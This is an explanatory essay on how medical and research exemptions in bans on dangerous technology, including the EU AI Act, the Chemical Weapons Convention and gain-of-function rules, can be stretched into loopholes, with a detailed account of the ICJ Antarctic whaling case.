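# Medical and research exemptions as loopholes in bans on dangerous technology

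## How bans are written and how exemptions get stretched

Most bans on dangerous technology include exemptions for medicine and research. The treaty against chemical weapons lets hospitals and laboratories keep toxic chemicals, and the European Union's AI Act forbids employers to use software to infer their staff's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. These exemptions protect useful work that many bans would otherwise stop, but they also give anyone who wants to do the forbidden thing a reason to call it medicine or research. Lawyers, scientists and arms control specialists disagree about how much damage this does and what drafters should do about it. Legislators now face the same problem as they write bans on particular uses of AI.

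### Why bans carry exemptions

The same substance can treat people in one setting and kill them in another. In October 2002, about 50 Chechen separatist guerrillas seized a Moscow theatre and took some 750 people hostage. Russian special forces released a derivative of fentanyl, an opiate anaesthetic, into the ventilation system and then stormed the building. About 125 hostages died of overdose and more than 600 survived, according to the microbiologist Mark Wheelis in *“Nonlethal” Chemical Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003).

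A flat ban on this family of drugs would prevent both surgeons and soldiers from using them, and the governments that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 did not attempt one. The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its definition of these weapons covers all toxic chemicals except those intended for four groups of purposes: peaceful work such as medicine, farming and research; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

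Software and data raise the same difficulty. An AI system that produces realistic images of the naked body can make an anatomical simulation for a doctor, or a fake intimate picture of someone who never agreed to it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans the fake pictures and states that the ban does not cover medical simulations and mammograms made with the patient's consent, or images that doctors need to treat a patient who cannot consent. Face photographs that a university collects to study errors in face recognition could also train a system for tracking people through a city.

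Some exemptions exist because the ban depends on them. Someone has to test gas masks against real agents. Someone also has to check whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material, and the only sure way is to try to make it do so.

### The EU AI Act in outline

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 2 sets its scope, and Article 5 lists the practices it bans, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of face images to build recognition databases, and inferring emotions in workplaces and schools. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to a European Commission report on the list of banned practices. A breach of Article 5 can bring a fine of up to 35 million euros or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according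 to *Chapter XII*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act's penalty rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026. Among other changes, it added bans to Article 5 on AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These new bans will apply from 2 December 2026, according to a guide to the rules by Latvijas Banka, the central bank of Latvia.

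Most of the bans in Article 5 cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, includes the definitions. Placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time, and "making available" covers any supply in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use in the EU, either to the organisation that will run it or for the supplier's own use.

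A company that opens its system to European customers over the internet has therefore placed it on the market, even if it charges nothing. A public authority that builds software to predict benefit fraud and runs it itself has put a system into service without selling anything. The second example comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a non-binding document that predates the two new bans. The Commission reads "use" broadly enough to include misuse that the supplier's contract ruled out.

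The Act does not apply to research and development on a system before someone places it on the market or puts it into service, so a laboratory can lawfully build and study a system that would be illegal to sell.

Whether a system counts as "put into service" also depends on its "intended purpose", meaning the use the supplier describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The supplier therefore writes much of the evidence about what its product is for.

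### Kinds of ban and kinds of exemption

Drafters can aim a ban at a thing, a use or a purpose. A ban on a thing forbids people to make or own it for any purpose. Wheelis argued for something close to this in urging governments to give up incapacitating chemical agents altogether. These agents, often derived from medical drugs, disable people by acting on the central nervous system. A ban on a use forbids one way of using a thing but still lets people own it. States adopted a ban of this kind on chemical weapons in the 1920s. A ban on a purpose makes the same act lawful or unlawful depending on what it is for. One of the 2026 amendments to the AI Act takes this approach. A person who uses an AI system breaks the new bans only by using it to produce the forbidden images on purpose, so an accidental result does not count.

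The treaties on chemical and biological weapons use a purpose test, which is a rule that depends on what something is intended for. Their test, called the general purpose criterion, bans agents unless they are intended for permitted purposes and their types and quantities match those purposes.

Each design has a drawback. A ban on a thing is the easiest to police, since an inspector only has to find the thing, but it also blocks medical use. A ban on a use can allow medical use, but it leaves stockpiles in place. A purpose test avoids both problems in principle, but purpose is hard to prove. In the Moscow case, Wheelis judged that the release of the gas did not violate the convention, because Russia was enforcing its own law on its own territory. The legality of the stock, however, depended on whether Russia had originally made and stored the agent for police work, which outsiders could not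 tell.

Exemptions also come in several legal forms:

- An exclusion takes an activity out of a law's scope altogether, so that none of its duties apply. Example: the AI Act does not cover AI systems that exist solely for scientific research.
- An exception belongs to a single prohibition and leaves the rest of the law in force. Example: an employer may infer emotions for medical reasons, but must still meet the Act's other duties.
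- A legal defence excuses conduct that would otherwise break the ban. Example: police who generate abuse images to investigate a crime can rely on a "without right" defence in national law.

The forms sometimes overlap. Article 5 of the AI Act introduces the "without right" defence with the word "except", so it looks like an exception, although its content comes from national criminal law. The practical difference is that someone who relies on an exception must still give the regulator whatever documents the rest of the law requires, whereas someone who relies on an exclusion has no obligations under that law, and the regulator may never learn that the activity exists.

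### Four ways to stretch an exemption

The crudest way to stretch an exemption is pretext, which means claiming a false medical or research purpose. For example, a company might sell a banned stimulant to nightclubs as "samples for a sleep study" even though it employs no researchers and records no results.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), a study of how companies might get around the AI Act, mentions Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under a research exemption, a practice that was challenged before an international court. It also mentions the defence for experimental use that judges created in American patent law. Several defendants tried to use that defence for commercial work and failed. So a pretext does not always succeed, at least when a court examines the facts.

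People can stretch an exemption without lying about the facts, by saying openly what they are doing and reading a word such as "medical" broadly enough to cover it. For example, a chain of spas might give its customers a sedative gas that the law reserves for medical use, arguing that rest is good for health and that whatever is good for health is medical.

Governments read treaties this way too. The Chemical Weapons Convention counts a chemical as toxic if it causes, among other things, "temporary incapacitation". It separately describes riot control agents, such as tear gas, as causing irritation or "disabling physical effects" that soon pass. Wheelis reported in 2003 that the United States, alone among some 150 parties, distinguished a disabling effect from temporary incapacitation and concluded that the convention allowed it to use tear gas in some military operations. The parties disagreed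 openly, and only about what a few words meant.

In self-approval, the party that benefits from an exemption decides whether it applies. Suppose the law forbids a laboratory to make a virus more dangerous unless the work is "necessary for public health", and the head of the laboratory, whose salary comes from the project, signs the form confirming that it is necessary.

A rule against lying does not solve this problem, because the head of the laboratory may be sincere. The AI Act also allows a form of self-approval, though outside its list of bans. A company whose system falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories can decide that the system poses no significant risk, and so escape most of the duties that come with the category. Yew and colleagues cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter among the critics of this filter. The company must write down its assessment before it releases the system,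 and the authorities can ask to see it, which provides some check, though a late one. For live face recognition by police in public places, the Act gives the decision to a court or an independent authority instead of the police. That body must approve each use beforehand or, in an emergency, receive the request within 24 hours.

Leakage occurs when data, tools or results from an exempt use move into uses the ban was meant to stop. Suppose a university records patients' voices under a research exemption to study the early signs of dementia. A former student later takes the resulting software to an insurance company, which uses it to screen applicants.

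Here the original claim of research was true, so an initial check of the purpose would have found nothing wrong. Yew and colleagues describe two ways research-only data sets have reached commercial products. Some companies do it deliberately, which critics call "data laundering". Others do it by accident, because the same team may do both research and product work, and large organisations have trouble tracing where their data came from. Physical stocks can also be diverted from their permitted use. Wheelis feared that armed forces would find the incapacitating agents held by police nearly irresistible.

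### Avoision and the word "loophole"

Some of this conduct is plainly illegal, some is plainly legal, and some falls in between. Legal scholars call the last kind "avoision", a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion". It keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Yew and colleagues also require that the conduct be profitable, for instance by saving the cost of compliance.

A company might rely on the AI Act's research exclusion for a system that manipulates its users. If it sells the system to the public and calls the sales an experiment, it is breaking the law, because research is not the system's sole purpose. If it only studies the system in a laboratory to learn how manipulation works, it is using the exclusion honestly. It would be engaging in avoision if it ran the project as research while expecting the results to end up in products, and took care not to find out whether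 they had. Yew and colleagues call this last pattern willful blindness.

Using an exemption as a pretext is usually a clear breach of the ban once the pretext is proved. Broad readings and self-approval are more typical of avoision, the gray area between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, because the wording or the procedure does leave room for them.

The AI Act gives companies a financial reason to look for such room. Its fines make open violation risky, and Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as 400,000 euros for some systems and raise development costs by as much as 17%. They acknowledge that, as of 2025, there was little documented avoision of the Act. Their catalogue is a set of hypotheses about what companies could do, supported largely by episodes from other fields of law.

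The concept's second condition is weak because people disagree about what a law is for. The AI Act's declared aims are to promote innovation and to protect people from harm. Yew and colleagues consider it avoision for a company to rely on the research exclusion while keeping its findings secret, although they grant that the Act does not tie the exclusion to openness. The company could argue that private research is part of the innovation legislators wanted to support, which is consistent with the exclusion's wording.

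"Loophole" is a contested label for the same reason. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats research on people's responses to subliminal or deceptive AI as deliberately permitted, reasoning that the findings can make later systems safer. Critics quoted by Yew and colleagues call the same exclusion a "potential loophole" that could let a company pass off the real deployment of a banned system as an experiment "in the wild". Both sides agree on what the provision allows but disagree about whether legislators meant to allow it, or should have. The law enforcement clause of the Chemical Weapons Convention divides people in a similar way. Governments deliberately negotiated it into the text, but Wheelis, who accepted that it made the Moscow operation lawful, still thought that stockpiles kept under it would subvert the treaty.

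## Three views of medical and research exemptions

People who agree that exemptions get stretched still disagree about the remedy. Some would narrow or remove the exemptions. Others would keep them wide, because they expect a ban without them to do more harm than the abuse it prevents. Still others would leave the wording largely as it is but have someone other than the beneficiary grant the exemption and check its use. Much of the argument comes from the dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent, such as a virus, new or stronger properties. Few of the people involved hold only one of these views.

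### Narrowing or removing exemptions

The case for narrow exemptions is that if nobody can check a laboratory's purpose, a rule that depends on purpose favours whoever is willing to lie. A laboratory that grows a virus to test a vaccine may use the same equipment and staff training as one that grows it for a weapon. An inspector can count the flasks but has to rely on what people say they are for. Wheelis encountered this problem with the gas used in Moscow, and wanted governments to give up the whole class of agents.

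Costly rules also give people a reason to reclassify their activities. Yew and colleagues give the example of a 2001 Chrysler model, which the company designed to count as a light truck because American environmental rules were easier on trucks than on passenger cars. But imported trucks were taxed, so Chrysler brought the vehicles in as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats to make them trucks again. A research exemption creates a similar incentive, which grows as the ban gets stricter. Yew and colleagues point out that the AI Act's research exclusion does not clearly rule out commercial research, so a company facing high compliance costs has a reason to keep a project in its research department for as long as it can.

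Honest laboratories have accidents too, so for some work the purpose hardly matters. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, by the epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), made this argument about experiments that create flu viruses able to spread between mammals. They put the rate of accidental infection in American high-containment laboratories at two for every 1,000 years of laboratory work. At that rate, ten laboratories working for a decade would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection. They also cited an estimate that such an infection has at least a 10% chance of spreading widely. Together, these figures imply about a 2% chance that a research programme of this size would start a widespread outbreak. They considered this risk too high to ignore, given how many people a flu pandemic can kill.

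They then asked what the public gets in return. The Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics, allows a dangerous experiment only if its humanitarian importance justifies the risk and no safer method would produce the same results for society. The code concerns research on human participants, but Lipsitch and his co-authors extend it to people outside the laboratory. The ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* explains that they think the reasons behind the code apply to risky research in general.

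How strict the second condition is depends on what counts as an alternative. Under its rules at the time, the U.S. health department asked whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question. Lipsitch and Galvani wanted to ask whether safer work could bring the same benefit to public health. Suppose a team wants to know whether a particular bird flu could evolve to spread between people. If only making the virus can answer that question, the experiment passes the department's test. But if the goal is to protect people from the next pandemic, the same money might do more good spent on a vaccine against all strains of flu, and the experiment would then fail Lipsitch and Galvani's test. The philosopher Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, made a similar criticism of the department's later rules, which he thought overlooked how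 different experiments can serve the same values.

Some who hold this view conclude that certain research should not be done by anyone, for any reason. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) rules out some gain-of-function work "in any circumstance". A proposal for AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a coalition of states restrict research that contributes to the most advanced general systems. Its drafters fear catastrophe from AI that far exceeds human ability. They want the restrictions "as narrow as possible", so that developers could still build safe AI for specific tasks, but they expect that the restrictions might later have to cover other approaches to AI.

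The argument depends heavily on the factual claim that safer research would bring the same benefits, which Lipsitch and Galvani defended in detail for flu. They also called for a quantitative analysis of risks and benefits, and complained that the U.S. health department required one but had never made any public, so their conclusion is provisional. The argument from accidents also covers fewer technologies than the other two, because a single infection with a virus can start a pandemic, while an emotion recognition system that leaks from a laboratory does harm only where someone installs it.

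Holders of this view can answer that a ban does not need to judge purposes if its drafters choose carefully what to ban. Their best example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built entirely from mirror images of the molecules in natural cells. They might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. According to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024), 38 researchers called for a halt to efforts to create them unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of these researchers explained their reasons in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* and described themselves as "passionate defenders" of free research who rarely call for a ban.

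The proposed halt covers only whole organisms. Single mirror molecules may be useful as drugs. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, a page from the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genomics centre, recommends that research on these molecules continue because it does not directly enable anyone to make mirror bacteria. A regulator could enforce this limit without asking why a laboratory wanted the organism.

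Mirror bacteria are an easy case, however, because nobody has made one and no patient depends on one. Even so, the scientists have had more success getting statements than binding rules. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed the warnings.

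### Keeping exemptions wide

Defenders of wide exemptions say that dangerous and useful work often rely on the same methods. In a joint statement, *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues, 2023), 156 virologists made this case. They noted that gain-of-function methods had enabled bacteria to make human insulin and some viruses to kill tumours. They also credited work on more dangerous viruses with showing, years before COVID-19, that bat coronaviruses threatened people. They warned that if Congress passed laws restricting research, the country could be less able to predict and respond to new viral threats. Members of the Australasian Virology Society endorsed the statement.

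A ban without exemptions can also block defences against the danger it addresses. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a Californian hospital, argued in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that hospitals cannot prevent infections that scientists have not studied. In the same article, Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, proposed funding safer facilities and better training instead of risking a ban on research that could help detect or treat disease.

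Uncertainty can also stop lawful work. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the American policy of July 2026 had broad definitions, high penalties, and an ambiguous line between forbidden research and research that needs review. Reardon (2026) reported in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the government meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. A scientist who faces an unclear rule and a heavy penalty can stay safe by choosing another topic, and nobody records the experiments not done. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, see a similar danger for AI researchers, who may lose the protection of the EU AI Act's research exclusions by publishing their models in the usual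 way.

In Europe this view also has a basis in fundamental rights. Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that scientific research be free of constraint, and according to the AI Act's preamble, the Act should respect freedom of science. Article 52 of the Charter allows necessary and proportionate limits on this right, but a legislator who restricts research has to show that the restriction is needed. The scientists who oppose mirror bacteria would reverse that burden by requiring proof of safety before anyone makes them.

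A ban also needs the cooperation of the people it regulates, who are often the only ones able to recognise a dangerous experiment. Their support can depend on how the ban is drafted. In May 2024, Gronvall was "cautiously optimistic" about an earlier American policy because it recognised the value of research needed during a crisis (Zimmer and Mueller 2024, The New York Times), but she was hostile to the 2026 policy. Lipsitch, who had campaigned for stricter controls, told Reardon that the new policy could prove too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how officials applied it. The reactions of a few experts do not show that laboratories will comply less, but they suggest that loose drafting can lose a ban the support of some people who would otherwise be likely to favour it.

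This view is vulnerable because it asks the public to accept scientists' own estimate of their work's value. In *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, the biologist Bahry (2023) replied that the riskiest experiments had brought fewer benefits than the virologists implied. Many of the successes the virologists list are also irrelevant, since a ban on making pathogens more dangerous would not affect insulin-producing bacteria. Goodrum and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of virology experiments could not make a virus more likely to cause a pandemic. They also accepted that some experiments carry more risk than benefit and that there must be ways to prevent them. Even a wide exemption therefore needs a limit and someone to apply it. Goodrum and colleagues would leave these decisions to scientists with the relevant expertise, overseen by Congress, rather than settle them in legislation.

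Their best reply is that legislators rarely write the precise ban the other side has in mind. When President Trump ordered tighter rules on gain-of-function research in May 2025, several experts feared that the vague wording would catch studies with low risks and high potential benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The government took 14 months to turn the order into a detailed policy, and the microbiology society still found its central distinction ambiguous. Policy also seldom changes as fast as technology, so oversight has to be flexible, Wolinetz (2024) told a U.S. Senate committee. A broad exemption leaves room for work the drafters did not foresee.

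### Changing who grants exemptions

People who want to reform the procedure see self-approval as the main problem. In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, testimony to the same Senate committee, the biologist Esvelt (2024) objected that the American agencies that fund high-risk research also regulate it. He noted that even the chair of the national biosecurity advisory board reported to a department whose research the board was supposed to oversee, and that the department could ignore or dismiss the chair.

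Esvelt did not want more regulation of his own laboratory. But he thought public mistrust also harms science, and that scientists cannot earn trust while they insist on regulating themselves. He proposed an independent board that would decide whether the benefits of a risky proposal exceed its dangers. The board would include scientists, security analysts, diplomats and members of the public.

The idea has support from people with quite different politics. *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, calls for final approval of grants for such research to come from an independent commission whose members have no agency bias and no private financial interest in the outcome. Lipsitch and Galvani, who wanted to narrow what researchers may do, also asked that people with an interest in performing or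 funding the experiments not dominate the assessment. Klotz and Koblentz, two arms control specialists, judged that the U.S. health department's December 2017 rules contained reasonable principles for weighing risks and benefits, but thought the review process could be stronger.

Arms control writers add declarations, which require no one's approval. Before the Chemical Weapons Convention's Second Review Conference in 2008, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, and its working group of scientists asked governments to declare the types and quantities of toxic chemicals they keep for law enforcement. They feared that a state could otherwise use the law enforcement exemption to disguise a stockpile meant for war. Other governments could check the declared figures against the convention's limits on types and quantities. For example, if a country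 with a small police force declared many tonnes of a powerful sedative, its neighbours could ask it to explain the amount.

The Center also wanted governments to question one another more often through the treaty's consultation process, and to set up a working group on what "law enforcement" means and how to judge which chemicals suit it. It did not expect quick agreement, but it hoped governments would at least put their own interpretations on the record, which would make later disputes easier to settle.

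Time limits and inspection are related remedies. Under a sunset clause, an exemption ends on a set date unless someone renews it, so the beneficiary has to make the case again with current evidence. Governments had to do this for asthma inhalers under the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Inspectors check whether the work matches the application. If a hospital gets permission to use a banned sedative for two years, an inspector can compare its stock with its patient records. To renew the permission, the hospital has to show that there is still no substitute.

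All of this assumes that dangerous cases reach the people who are supposed to judge them. A board usually sees only the projects that applicants send it, and a declaration covers only what a government chooses to declare. Researchers may have to decide for themselves whether their work needs review, which brings back self-approval at an earlier stage. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because the people who understand an experiment best often work in the same field as the researchers or depend on the same funders. Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant quoted by Infection Control Today, asked what gap another American oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members.

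Reformers can reply that a false statement is much easier to prove than a hidden intention. If a government declares 50 kilograms of a chemical and inspectors find five tonnes, nobody has to prove what the rest was for. The same is true of a laboratory that describes one experiment in its application and performs another. Audits can also reach researchers who never apply, and the American policy of 2026 provides for random checks on scientists who state that their work needs no review. These measures work best when there is something to count or compare, so they help less with software, which a company can copy without anything going missing.

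### The questions on which the views part

The three views give different answers to six questions, and evidence from actual bans can help with each of them.

- Can anyone test a claimed purpose? People who would narrow exemptions think outsiders usually cannot. Defenders of wide exemptions need some test to work, because otherwise they have no answer to a laboratory that lies. Reformers expect a test to work if the applicant had to put the purpose, methods and quantities on record beforehand.

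- Does the wording matter more, or the procedure? If vague words cause most of the trouble, drafters should spend their effort on definitions. If the trouble comes from self-interested readings, a better definition will disappoint them, because the same people will apply it. The two can also interact, since an independent board still needs a standard to apply.

- Who should decide whether an exemption applies? Goodrum and colleagues trust scientists who know the field. Esvelt would add outsiders, including members of the public, because specialists have careers and budgets at stake. Some supporters of narrow exemptions would leave nobody with discretion over the most dangerous work.

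- Does exempt work stay exempt? Leakage is awkward for defenders of wide exemptions, since more exempt work means more that can leak. It also weakens a review that happens only once, because a board can approve an honest project whose results another organisation misuses years later.

- Can an exemption be closed? Much of the appeal of time limits depends on this. An exemption that lets a clinic use a banned substance may create suppliers, trained staff and patients who all have reasons to want it renewed. If governments can still end exemptions once substitutes exist, a generous one at the start carries less risk. If they cannot, drafters have more reason to be strict from the beginning.

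- What do narrow exemptions cost? The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for American legislators, records the claim of some scientists that they need this research to develop better medical countermeasures. Lipsitch and Galvani thought that safer methods would serve public health better. The dispute is hard to settle by observation, because a vaccine that nobody developed leaves as little trace as a pandemic that never began.

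## Can a court tell research from a pretext? The Antarctic whaling case

People who want to narrow exemptions doubt that outsiders can test a claimed purpose. In 2014 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that settles disputes between states, had to attempt this in a case about Japanese whaling near Antarctica. Whaling is not a dangerous technology, but the judges had to decide what "for purposes of scientific research" means in an exemption to a ban.

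### Article VIII and Japan's permits

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling is meant to conserve whales and let the whaling industry develop in an orderly way. Its detailed rules are in an annex, which member governments can change by a three-quarters vote in the International Whaling Commission. In 1982 the commission adopted a moratorium that set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season.

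Article VIII lets any member government give its own nationals a permit to kill whales for research, in whatever numbers and on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". Whaling under a valid permit is exempt from the moratorium. The government must report its permits, share its results, and show its proposals in advance to the commission's Scientific Committee, which can comment on them but cannot refuse them. The article also requires governments to process the whales as far as practicable, so the meat can be sold. The system amounts to self-approval, because a government that wants its ships to keep whaling also decides whether their work is research.

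Japan objected to the moratorium at first but withdrew its objection in 1986. The moratorium bound Japan after the 1986–87 season, and the next season Japan started a research programme called JARPA. Over the programme's 18 years, Japanese crews killed more than 6,700 minke whales, a small species. In November 2005 Japan began JARPA II, which had no end date. The yearly target for minke whales rose from about 400 to about 850, and the plan added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The government issued the permits to a foundation that it subsidised and supervised.

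Australia sued Japan in 2010, and New Zealand intervened. Australia called the research a guise for commercial whaling. It quoted a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the goal was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan replied that Australia had taken such remarks out of context. It said it had set out to collect data because other governments had cited a lack of data to justify the moratorium.

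### The test the Court chose

In *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014), the International Court of Justice first held that a government may refuse a permit or attach conditions to it, but that whether the whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". Japan had argued that judges could intervene only if its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, it accepted a stricter standard, under which a decision must be objectively reasonable and rest on coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence.

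The judges then read the phrase as two requirements. The programme had to involve "scientific research", and the killing had to be "for purposes of" that research. Australia proposed four criteria for the first requirement: defined and achievable objectives, lethal methods only where nothing else would work, peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The Court rejected these criteria as a definition because they largely described what one expert regarded as good science, but it did not offer its own. It found that JARPA II could broadly be called scientific research because scientists systematically collected and analysed data.

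The case therefore depended on the meaning of "for purposes of". The Court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives, without judging the scientific merit of those objectives or requiring the best possible design. It also did not look for hidden motives, reasoning that states often pursue several goals at once. But the research objectives alone had to justify the number of whales killed, and the government that issued the permits had to explain its decision.

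Suppose a project needs to kill 100 whales to answer its question. The exemption still covers the project if the organisers sell the meat to pay for the work, but not if they kill 150 whales to balance the budget.

### The evidence

The Court's concern was the number of whales killed, not the use of lethal methods as such. Both sides agreed that researchers can examine internal organs and stomach contents only by killing whales. One judge asked Japan how it had studied non-lethal methods, such as small tissue samples and satellite tags, before it set its targets. Japan pointed to two documents. One was a single page from 1997 summarising a disagreement within the Scientific Committee. The other was an unpublished paper from 2007, two years after JARPA II began, which discussed the earlier programme and called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research.

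Japan said it needed more whales because JARPA II had more ambitious aims, including modelling how whale species compete for food. The judges found that the two programmes overlapped considerably in their aims and methods. Japan had also started JARPA II a year before the Scientific Committee's final review of JARPA, saying it wanted no gap in the data.

Japan's own tables showed how much the targets depended on its choices. Suppose 90% of mature female minke whales are pregnant at the start of a study, and researchers want to know whether that share is falling. To detect a decline at a rate of 1.5%, they need 663 whales a year if the study lasts six years, but only 87 a year if it lasts twelve. If they look only for a decline of 2% or more, a six-year study needs 348 a year. The Court did not say which choice was best, but it objected that Japan had barely explained most of its choices,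 even though they consistently led to a total of about 850. This supported Australia's claim that Japan had started with the total and worked backwards.

The plan's targets for the other two species were too small by Japan's own calculations. Its scientists needed at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect a certain change in the age of sexual maturity, but the target was 50. Lars Walløe, a Norwegian professor who testified for Japan, thought the minke target was of the right magnitude. But he called the fin whale proposal "not very well conceived", partly because the ships could take only the smaller animals.

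The catches also differed widely from the plan:

| Species | Yearly target | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in 2005–06, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50, after two trial seasons with a target of 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after two trial seasons with a target of zero | None |

Japan attributed the shortfall in minke whales to a ship fire and to sabotage by anti-whaling activists, and said it had spared the humpbacks at the request of the commission's chair. The Court accepted that sabotage might have played a part, but Japan never revised its targets or objectives. Japan said it could still get useful results from fewer whales by working longer or accepting less accuracy, which made the judges doubt that it had ever needed 850. It also said it could study fin and humpback whales without killing them.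 The judges replied that the model of competition between species then did not strictly require lethal methods.

Other features of JARPA II added to these doubts. The commission's guidelines call for a time frame with intermediate targets, but the programme was open-ended. After about 3,600 minke whales had died, Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, which together used data from nine whales and did not relate to the programme's objectives. The Court also saw little evidence of cooperation with other research institutions, even Japanese ones.

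The most direct evidence of motive played only a small part in the court's decision. In October 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary subcommittee that the programme "was necessary to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat". A court looking for a pretext might have based its decision on this statement, but the judges used it only to reject Japan's argument that research whaling, unlike commercial whaling, also targets species of little commercial value.

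The Court held by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. It ordered Japan to revoke them and issue no more for JARPA II. It did not have to find that the whaling was commercial, because it read the bans, including the moratorium, as covering all whaling except research and aboriginal subsistence hunting.

### The dissents

In *Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham*, Abraham (2014) argues that the words "for purposes of" refer to the aims someone really pursues, and that a court cannot discover those aims by grading the design of a study. He thought Australia was in substance accusing Japan of bad faith. International law presumes good faith, so Australia needed strong evidence. In his view, the majority instead made Japan justify itself and counted every uncertainty against it, although "doubts are not proof". He considered a poorly designed research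 programme to be research all the same, and would have found a breach only if the methods were manifestly unsuited to the stated aims or the number of whales was manifestly excessive.

*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* (2014) objected that the reasonableness test appears nowhere in the convention. Yusuf thought reviewing research plans was a job for the Scientific Committee. The committee had criticised earlier proposals from South Korea and the Soviet Union, but it had never recommended that Japan withhold the permits for JARPA II, and it had recommended using some of the programme's data. He also found it paradoxical to call an activity scientific research and then deny that it was for purposes of research. He added that the majority never said what a reasonable sample would be.

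The majority's reasoning suggests that it would resolve the paradox by separating the programme from the killing. Similarly, a hospital that orders ten times as much of a restricted sedative as its patients need is still practising medicine, even though the surplus is not for medicine. The Scientific Committee cannot bind anyone and usually does not adopt a majority view when its members disagree. In 2005, 63 members declined to take part in its review of the JARPA II plan. Nick Gales, an expert witness for Australia, said in the Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling* that others often dismissed criticism in the committee as politically motivated, which made many scientists reluctant to take sides.

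Abraham's complaint about the burden of proof is harder to answer. His two situations are close to the majority's own test, differing mainly in the word "manifestly" and in which side should lose when there is doubt. The majority never showed how many minke whales would have been too many, and Walløe had estimated that one of the central measurements required about 900 a year. But only Japan knew how it had chosen its numbers, and it had accepted that its reasoning must be coherent. If a government that grants itself an exemption also gets the benefit of every doubt, a court can review very little. Abraham's criticism also applies less to the findings on fin and humpback whales, because those findings relied on the Japanese scientists' own arithmetic.

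### The new programme and Japan's departure

In November 2014 Japan proposed a successor programme called NEWREP-A, which would kill up to 333 minke whales a year for 12 years. In *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*, the Fisheries Agency of Japan explained how the new plan addressed each of the Court's criticisms. It said Japan had now examined non-lethal methods and given reasons for its sample size. The programme had an end date, a review after six years and a backup plan in case of disruption, and the agency promised more effort to publish in peer-reviewed journals.

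The commission's expert panel concluded that the proposal did not demonstrate a need to kill whales, according to Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015). The panel asked Japan to spend another two to three years gathering information, RNZ (2015) reported. Australian scientists argued that Japan had added non-lethal elements to make the programme "appear less focused on lethal methods", in a submission quoted in X-Ray Mag's *Japan's plan to revive its outlawed whaling hits a snag* (2015). But Japan's Fisheries Agency and Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Result of the International Whaling Commission’s Scientific Committee (SC) review* (2015) that the commission's Scientific Committee saw "substantial progress" on several of the panel's recommendations. None of these reviewers could stop the programme, because Japan still issued its own permits.

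In October 2015 Japan also excluded disputes about living marine resources from the Court's jurisdiction. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explains in *ICJ and Japan* that the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea has its own procedures for such disputes, in which scientific experts can take part. Legal Planet pointed out that opponents could still use those procedures, which include compulsory arbitration, but could no longer return to the court that had ruled against Japan.

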